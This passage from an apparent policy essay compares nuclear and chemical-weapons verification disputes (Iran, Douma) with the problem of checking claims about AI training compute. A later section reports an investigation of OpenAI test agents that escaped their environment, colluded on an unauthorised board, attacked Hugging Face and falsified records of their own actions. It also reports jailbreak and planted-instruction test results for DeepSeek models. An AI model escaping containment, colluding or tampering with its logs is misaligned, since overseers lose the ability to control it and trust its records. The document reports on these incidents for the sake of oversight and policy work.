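Even the findings could mislead, because the Joint Commission, on which Iran and the other parties sat, had secretly agreed not to count some low-enriched uranium in waste towards the limit. It also let Iran keep 19 oversized "hot cells", shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, revealed these exemptions in September 2016. Until then, even someone who trusted the inspectors completely could have misunderstood the statement about 300 kg, because the parties had changed what counted. An AI agreement could have the same problem if a private committee decided that some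 kinds of computation did not count towards the threshold, so outsiders need to know the counting rules even if they never see the logs.

The Brookings commentary points out that nobody in this dispute seriously alleged that Iran had hidden a violation, and that many of those who complained about missing detail had disliked the deal from the start. But governments friendly to the deal complained too. An official from a European country that had negotiated it told Davenport (2016), in *Officials Differ on Iran Deal Reporting*, that "more transparency equals more trust". Another European official, however, thought that not every detail needed to be public, and the American ambassador considered the detail sufficient.

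There is some evidence that Iran agreed to the deal because of the secrecy. Hibbs reports that, according to the negotiators, Iran would not have accepted the deal without a confidentiality provision, though the negotiators had an interest in presenting a concession as unavoidable. Amano gave a different reason for the shorter reports, saying that new resolutions had replaced the ones the old reports were based on. Lincy and Milhollin reply that the new resolutions contained no instruction to report less. If they are right, the agency could have published more without reopening the deal.

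The governments that had signed the deal could still get the information they wanted from technical briefings and private channels. Hibbs thought this was dangerous because the parties could settle small violations quietly, and Iran might learn that it could get away with larger ones. In early 2016, Iran exceeded the deal's 130-tonne limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, by 0.9 tonnes. The agency reported the excess openly, and Iran shipped the surplus abroad. Such reporting gave outsiders a reason to believe the agency's favourable findings too.

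### Secret tips and suspicious governments

The agency also has to protect the intelligence that governments give it about one another. Acton explains that its inspectors can visit a site to confirm or disprove a suspicion because countries regard them as legitimate. If they seem to work for the intelligence services, they may lose that advantage.

By 2012, several member states were asking whether this had happened. In the earlier article on the agency's use of intelligence, Hibbs recounts that Russia had begun to call the system "intelligence-driven", while the agency preferred "information-driven". Russia had objected in 2011 when Amano, relying partly on intelligence, suggested that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. Russian officials worried that bad information could give the United States a pretext to interfere in countries friendly to Russia. Iran's ambassador went further and accused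 Western countries of using the agency to obtain developing countries' secrets.

Governments often scrub their intelligence before handing it over, which makes it harder to authenticate. This mattered in November 2012, when officials from a country critical of Iran leaked a graph with calculations of a nuclear explosion to the Associated Press. Hibbs thought the agency had probably already seen the graph and that its staff had argued about whether it was genuine. Outside physicists soon noticed that the numbers were inconsistent. This did not prove the graph was forged, since an Iranian scientist could have made the mistake. But it gave the public a reason for caution that the agency could not provide, because it would neither confirm nor deny having the document.

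The wider dispute eased once the agency explained its methods. In September 2012, member states asked Amano to explain how the whole system worked. The agency produced a paper in 2013 and a longer one in 2014, after many consultations. The papers described the kinds of information it used and how it evaluated them, without revealing any particular tip. The agency's General Conference, where every member has a seat, welcomed the clarifications in September 2014. Russia continued to criticise the approach, but most of the other doubters had wanted to know about the method and did not need to see the intelligence.

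### When the finding itself is dangerous

Iran's mistrust of the agency deepened after June 2025. On 12 June, the Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Iranian officials accused the agency of supplying a pretext for the attack and letting confidential information reach Israel, and Iran suspended cooperation. That November, Iran's ambassador to the agency blamed the attacks for the breakdown in cooperation, in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025).

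The accusations have continued. In November 2026, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused Amano's successor, Rafael Grossi, of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Ten days later, an Iranian spokesman complained in Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) that the agency's reports kept leaking to Western media because of American and European pressure.

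The complaint about leaked reports is partly correct, as the Associated Press story from two days earlier shows. But the leak need not have come from the agency's management, because every member government had a copy. Eslami's charge against Grossi is much more serious, and he has not published any evidence that proves it. But the agency cannot open its files to show what it did and did not pass on. Independent auditors with access to its computer logs could at least report whether anyone had copied Iranian data without permission, though they could not rule out a private conversation.

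The agency has not been able to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium since the 2025 bombing and has no access to the bombed sites. By late 2026, the only facility it had inspected in Iran since June was Bushehr, an undamaged power plant. At the Board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They said no technical obstacle prevented inspections. Iran answers that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme.

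A stronger promise of confidentiality would not solve this problem. If inspectors found the missing uranium, they would have to report its status to the Board, which includes the United States. Even a short report that the uranium was intact at a particular site could give Washington a target. The adaptation cost, in Carnegie and Carson's sense, would be another air strike. Iran may also have other reasons to keep inspectors out, such as preserving its bargaining power or hiding a violation. But an innocent government under the same threat might also refuse inspections, so outsiders can infer less from Iran's refusal than they could in peacetime.

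An agreement to limit AI could face this difficulty if one side threatened to bomb undeclared data centres. Cryptography can hide a laboratory's code, but inspectors who found an undeclared data centre would still have to report its location.

### Douma and the dissenting inspectors

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that the Syrian government was about to recapture. Rescue workers and Western governments said a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine. Syria and Russia said rebels and rescuers had staged the scene. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the site. The main governments had therefore committed themselves to an answer before the inspectors made any finding.

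The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had a mandate to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In its final report, dated 1 March 2019, it found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used. It published summaries of laboratory results, witness accounts and engineering studies of two yellow gas cylinders found in damaged buildings. It withheld the names of witnesses, staff and outside experts, and much of the underlying data. The confidentiality rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention protected some of this material, and witnesses living under the Syrian government needed anonymity.

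The report did not mention that OPCW staff had disagreed among themselves. In May 2019, a group of British academics published a leaked assessment by an OPCW engineer, Ian Henderson. He thought someone had more likely placed the cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. Later that year, WikiLeaks published more documents, including a June 2018 email in which an inspector protested that his superiors' edits had made an earlier draft misleading. He believed the evidence then available did not justify the draft's confidence about chlorine.

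Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director general, asked independent investigators to look into the leaks. In February 2020 he released their findings. They had concluded that Henderson was not a member of the mission and that the second inspector had left the organisation before the mission did most of its work. Arias said the two men could not accept that the evidence did not support their views, and he stood by the report. The OPCW said it had passed Henderson's assessment to the team responsible for identifying culprits, because the mission's mandate did not cover who put the cylinders there.

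The inquiry examined who had broken the confidentiality rules, so it could show that the dissenters had incomplete information but could not settle whether their technical arguments were right, which was the question that mattered to anyone who doubted the finding. Henderson repeated those arguments by video to members of the UN Security Council in January 2020, at a meeting that Russia had called.

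Dissent alone proves very little. Suppose that 20 specialists work on a case and each has an independent 10% chance of rejecting a correct conclusion. The chance that at least one objects is 88%, so an outsider should expect a dissenter even when the finding is right. Outsiders therefore need to judge whether the objection is sound. If the OPCW had published Henderson's main argument in 2019 along with its reasons for rejecting it, engineers could have compared the two. Because the argument leaked, many readers saw it as something the organisation had tried to suppress, and the dispute shifted from the physical damage to the organisation's honesty.

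Some outsiders had tested part of the case without the OPCW's files. In June 2018, *The New York Times*, working with the research groups Forensic Architecture and Bellingcat, used videos and photographs to build a model of one of the buildings. They concluded that the cylinder on its roof had fallen from the air. Critics used some of the same pictures to argue the opposite, but both sides could at least point to the dent or the hole in the roof they disagreed about.

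### Naming a culprit

A separate OPCW team, the Investigation and Identification Team, published its report on Douma on 27 January 2023. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team identified. The team studied 70 samples and statements from 66 witnesses, and outside specialists modelled how the cylinders fell and how the gas spread. The team also considered the theory that someone had staged the attack, and explained why the evidence did not support it.

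This came much closer to being checkable than the 2019 report. A sceptical engineer could examine the reasoning about the cylinders and a chemist the reasoning about the samples, though neither could interview the witnesses or repeat the laboratory work. It also came almost five years after the attack. Syria, which had refused to cooperate with the team, called the report false. Russia also rejected it and has continued to deny that the Syrian air force carried out the attack.

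The additional evidence did not narrow the disagreement, which suggests that secrecy was not Russia's real objection. Russia was fighting on the Syrian government's side and had said in the first days that the attack was a fabrication, so accepting the report would have meant admitting that Russia had protected the culprit.

### What Syria's new government has opened

President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and his successors have let inspectors back in. In July 2026, the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, which its members had suspended in 2021, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews 2026, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*). By September, it had confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor 2026, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*). Syria's state news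 agency describes the weapons that inspectors are helping to destroy as previously undeclared (Hammoud 2026, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*). In November, the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation (Ibrahim 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

These discoveries support the OPCW's long-standing suspicion that Assad's declaration was incomplete. They also make his government's denials about Douma less credible, but only indirectly, because a hidden stock of bombs does not show who dropped two chlorine cylinders there. The new government has strong reasons to expose its predecessor's crimes, so inspectors still need to check what it gives them.

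The change of government has affected the Douma evidence more directly by freeing witnesses to speak. In April 2018, Russia and Syria brought Syrians to The Hague to say publicly that there had been no chemical attack. In January 2025, three medical workers who had treated patients in Douma told the news agency AFP that Assad's government had forced them to give false testimony. Some of the most public evidence was therefore coerced. The OPCW had hidden the names of its own witnesses to protect them. Publishing those names in 2019 would have let outsiders question the witnesses, but also let Syrian intelligence find them.

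### Who could have been persuaded?

It is difficult to know how an opponent would have reacted to evidence that nobody released. But in a few cases people learned more after taking a position, and their reactions offer a rough test.

| Who | Position beforehand | What they then learned | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Cruz, 2015 | Opposed the Iran deal | Some details of the side arrangements | Opposed it |
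| Senator Cardin, 2015 | Undecided | A briefing without the text | Opposed it, mainly over its terms |
| IAEA members worried about intelligence, 2012–14 | Undecided | How the agency evaluates information | Most accepted the explanation |
| Russia on Douma, 2018–23 | Rejected the charge | The evidence in the 2023 report | Rejected it |

Cruz and Russia behaved as determined opponents would. So did President Trump, who had campaigned against the Iran deal and withdrew from it in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. He objected to what the deal allowed, and more detailed data on Iran's uranium stocks would not have changed that. Cardin, by contrast, asked for the Parchin text in good faith, but when he announced his opposition he concentrated on the uranium enrichment that the deal would eventually permit. Seeing the text might have removed one of his doubts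 without winning his vote.

An explanation seems to have changed minds only in the third row's case, which concerned a general method rather than an accusation against one country. Governments had less at stake, and the agency had two years to consult them. The European official who asked for fuller reports in 2016 also fits this pattern, since he supported the deal and wanted help defending it.

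Secrecy therefore seems to explain little of the hostility in these disputes, but it did harm by giving opponents a good argument. Pompeo could ask what the administration was hiding, and Russia could present Henderson as a man the OPCW had silenced, because in both cases there was a hidden document. An undecided listener could not tell whether either document mattered.

Even a few undecided listeners can determine the result. In September 2015, supporters of the Iran deal blocked a Senate vote against it with 42 senators, one more than they needed. When OPCW members suspended Syria's rights in 2021, 87 voted in favour, 15 voted against and 34 abstained. A formal AI treaty would be harder to get through the Senate because it would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. If all 100 voted and 30 opposed the treaty whatever the evidence, its supporters could lose only three of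 the other 70.

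## Can outsiders check claims about AI today?

Anyone with a seismometer in the right place can record an underground explosion, so a Norwegian foundation could study the alleged Chinese test of 2020 independently. An AI training run sends out no comparable signal. It uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does every other job on the same chips, and only the owner has the logs that distinguish one job from another. Outsiders checking a claim about AI today must rely on what they can observe from a distance, what the owner publishes, and what a few investigators and regulators are allowed to examine.

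### Buildings, electricity and chip sales

Satellite pictures can show a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and analysts can use these to estimate how many chips it could hold. If a site draws 100 megawatts and each H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the site could hold about 70,000 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, these could perform 10²⁶ operations in six weeks to train a model, or they could spend that time answering customers' questions, and the pictures would not show which. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and open sources only as less robust supplements to their six layers of verification.

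Chip sales give a rough estimate of the world's AI computing power. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running, if chips take three months to install. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. These figures help show which companies could carry out a very large run, but a 1% error in the number running is 160,000 chips, which is 16 times the detection limit estimated in *How to Catch a GPU*.

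Company spending also doesn't show which training runs a company has carried out. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s would cost about $140 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour and chips running at 40% of top speed. The quarter's spending could have paid for about 70 such runs, one much larger run, or none if most of the chips were serving customers.

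### How much computation did Claude take?

In December 2026, Anthropic published data that laboratories rarely share, showing how far off outside estimates of training computation can be. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, and his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many had taken far fewer. Public estimates had typically been too high, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心. Four days before Anthropic's publication, David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, had objected to a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which he considered about 100 times below the level of the leading models, according to EconoTimes'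 *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Outsiders commonly estimate training computation by multiplying a model's active parameters (the weights it uses at each step) by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it learned from, and then by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Anthropic publishes neither the parameter count nor the token count for Claude. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates such figures on the forum LessWrong, had worked partly from Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins. He revised his guess for the Opus 4 series after the disclosure, in a comment on backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

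| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Total tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training operations | 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |

When he changed two assumptions about things outsiders cannot observe, his estimate fell to a quarter of its original value, from above the 10²⁶ line to below it. No evidence available to outsiders had shown him that his first guess was too high.

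Anthropic had corrected an outsider before. It had contacted a writer after publication to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model, according to a note from the writer that Willison (2025) reposted in March 2025. In both cases, readers had to take the correction on trust as well. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it has argued since June 2026 that laws should apply from 10²⁵ operations, and evidence that strong models fall below 10²⁶ supports its argument. This interest is a reason to want someone else to check the figure, though not a reason to think it false, since many employees would know if it were.

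The disclosure also doesn't let outsiders tell whether any particular model used more than 10²⁶, which is what an inspector would most want to know. "Most" of the models could exclude the largest ones, and Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's top models, may well have used more than that.

### What the correction does to a threshold

Suppose an outside analyst estimates a model's compute at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and about two-thirds of such estimates fall within a factor of three of the truth. The chance that the model stayed below a threshold of 10²⁶ is about 16%. If the analyst then learns that such estimates run four times too high on average, the chance rises to about 60%. This correction turns a probable violation into probable compliance without any new information about the model itself. A government that had already made an accusation would have to withdraw it or defend a weak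 case.

Hidden sites also become more dangerous when training needs less computation. A facility with 10,000 H100s, near the supposed limit of detection, would need eight years at 40% of top speed to perform 10²⁷ operations, but less than ten months to perform 10²⁶. backslashN called the news "really bad" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute, including Plan A, which would publish advances in training methods on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored. Another reader concluded that a pause could not last as long as the planners had assumed. Nesov was less alarmed, because the danger depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that matching the first Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ operations even with this year's better methods.

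According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations, even if nothing slowed its research. It would still need a lot of computation for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. If he is right, both parties to Daley's agreement could obey a threshold of 10²⁶ and still get little of the warning they joined it for. California's and New York's laws would have the same problem, since they use 10²⁶ to define frontier models.

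Even with full access to the logs, outsiders would need a rule for which computation to count. When the European Union drafted its AI law, the first stage of training took 90–99% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Companies now also use large amounts of computation to generate training data or to teach one model from another's answers, and the rules often leave this out. Suppose a model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and its training data took another 5 × 10²⁵ to generate. It would be above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations only if the rule counted data generation. An agreement has to choose the rule before anyone looks at the data, because otherwise the party hurt by the result will dispute it.

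### The same curves, read two ways

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's pretraining loss figures in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on loss limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return. This is a little like the unravelling among Grossman's apple sellers, though both companies released their results and kept their methods secret.

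Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves, because each company measures loss on its own text. A common test set would make the loss values comparable, but it would not settle the disagreement about what loss is good for. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 versus 0.902), which suggests that GPT-4.5 is stronger. But o3 gained so much from reinforcement learning that it scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped the weaker GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3.

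Pachocki values loss because it gives a single number early, before the riskier stage of training begins. Kaplan objects that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't choose models by their loss. He also argues that a limit on loss could push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning. Both men have much of the same data but disagree about which risk is worse.

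### Six days inside OpenAI

Incidents are even harder to study from outside, because the evidence is mostly in the company's own files. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control such models, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

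They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had been scoring the agents on a test of hacking skill and unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

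The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. The company had planned a single two-day visit, but invited them back when they raised questions and pointed out that their data were incomplete. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They took no fee, but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to run experiments and analyse the material.

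OpenAI set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July and left out earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It withheld some numbers to protect intellectual property and allowed 30 of the private version's more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The public version paraphrases the rest and marks where it does so. According to a statement on the first page, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of information is missing, unlike readers of the first OPCW report on Douma.

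But the public cannot test the finding about why the agents attacked, because it depends on reading long transcripts and outsiders have at most 30 raw fragments of them. Even the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. A second team with the same files might reach the same conclusion, but nobody has published such a check.

The agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, they had succeeded in places, always on a small scale. They did this without the laboratory's help, whereas proposals for checking random samples of a log mostly treat the laboratory as the possible forger. If a laboratory published the fingerprint of such a log, the fingerprint would prove only that nobody had changed the log, including its false entries, since publication. Inspectors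 would need records from devices that the agents could not reach, such as the recorders on network cables that Cankaya proposes.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they depend on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They write that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The nuclear industry's confidential reviewers face the same choice between keeping access and speaking plainly. A legal right to investigate would remove most of this difficulty.

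### How readers took the report

The press mostly accepted the findings. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) used them to argue that laboratories can no longer guarantee that they can contain their agents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) compared the length of the investigators' 91-page report with that of the 37-page report OpenAI published the same day, and said in its headline that it would cover what the company had left out.

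The sharpest criticism came from a reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, who blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and a law to compel companies if they refused. The reader did not dispute any finding, so more quotations from the transcripts would not have answered the criticism.

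METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It now also wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A rival could learn a lot from training data, so a company would probably insist on more secrecy in return for that access.

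### What the European Commission can demand

European law gives a regulator some of the access that METR had to negotiate. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which is presumed of any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed. For example, signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

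| Information | What the Commission can see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | The figure, on request | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |
| Training data | Details, on request | A summary |
| The company's safety framework and its report on each model | The full documents | Summaries where these help to assess or reduce risks, without sensitive details |
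| Serious incidents | The company's reports | No general right to see them |
| Which models pose systemic risk | Notifications and supporting evidence | A list |

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, and to ask only for what they strictly need. The Commission could therefore ask Anthropic for the figures behind Kaplan's statement and find out whether he was right, but it could not simply publish them. This arrangement resembles a secretariat that keeps its files closed, but it differs from the draft AI treaty because the Commission answers to an elected parliament and to courts, where a company can challenge its decisions.

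The notifications could also correct public forecasts. Kumar and Manning (2025) predicted in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. If public estimates of training computation have been too high for other companies as well as Anthropic, such forecasts may also be too high. The Commission could publish a yearly count without exposing anyone's methods.

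Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies. It has not yet used these powers against OpenAI or Anthropic. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked the two companies how they contain and test their models.

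Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Transcripts could show what the agents did and which models were involved. But judges would have to decide whether a test that damages another company's systems still counts as exempt research, because even the companies' complete logs would not settle that.

### Testing a rival's models

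Governments can check some claims about foreign models without anyone's permission, because several leading Chinese companies publish their model weights. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI ran the models on its own servers and compared them with American models on 19 sets of tests.

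CAISI found the DeepSeek models weaker in most areas and easier to misuse. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

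CAISI published a long report on its methods and results. Some of the tests were public, so anyone with enough chips could repeat them on the same model weights. Others were private tests that it had built with universities and other agencies. A Chinese researcher who doubts the results of the private tests can't repeat those tests, and so has to trust an American agency.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said CAISI's report showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, an independent developer of open models, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no malicious code, back door or theft of data. Both claims can be true, because a model can be easy to misuse without containing malicious code. Lutnick and Hartford disagree about whether weak safeguards in a free model are a national-security threat or an ordinary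 defect that users can repair. In February 2025, when several countries restricted DeepSeek on official devices, China's foreign ministry said that Beijing never required companies to collect data illegally, and accused others of politicising technology. That reply was about how DeepSeek handles users' data, which tests on downloaded weights cannot examine.

Independent groups now make similar comparisons. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed the best open model for hacking tasks, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed ones. An analyst in Beijing could test the Z.ai model thoroughly. For the closed models, the analyst would have access only to what their owners sell, not to the stronger models they keep for themselves.

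Published weights reveal less about how a company trained a model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives figures of 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.8 million chip-hours. Anyone can confirm the number of parameters from the weights. By the usual formula, the parameter and token counts imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which the chips could have performed in the stated time at about a third of their top speed. The figures are consistent and plausible, but a company could also produce consistent figures by understating both the tokens and the hours.

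Many people took the resulting figure, about $5.6 million, as the cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Critics who put the company's real spending far higher were mostly counting other things, such as chip purchases, so complete receipts could have confirmed both numbers.

### Facts that are missing and meanings in dispute

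More data would help with some of these disputes far more than with others.

| Dispute | What more data could settle | What would remain a matter of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Did a given Claude model take more than 10²⁶ operations? | The amount used at each stage | Whether generating training data counts |
| Should laboratories limit loss? | How loss relates to ability in more models | Which risk matters more |
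| Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face? | Whether a second team reads the transcripts the same way | How far written reasoning explains an AI system's behaviour |
| Did the companies break the AI Act? | What the agents did, and in which tests | Whether the research exemption applies |
| Are DeepSeek's models dangerous? | How often they comply with harmful requests | How much risk is acceptable in a free model |

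To check the claims in the middle column, someone has to see the data, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes evaluators from several organisations with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how the company divides its computation. They could also check Kaplan's statement, which no one can check by satellite. The value of this to a sceptic will depend on who chooses the evaluators and whether they may publish findings the company dislikes.

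Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more regular system. Companies would log every job and publish how much of their computation goes to improving AI, serving customers and other uses. In their example, a company that slows down cuts the share for improving AI from 66% to 20%. They concede that a determined cheat could defeat the basic version, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. They also have to define which research counts as improving AI, because this can't be determined from the logs.

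With an error of that size, outsiders can tell whether a company has really moved from 66% to 20%, but not whether it has stayed under a compute threshold. If the 6% refers to total capacity, a company with a million H100s could leave 60,000 of them unexplained. Running at 40% of top speed, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in seven weeks.
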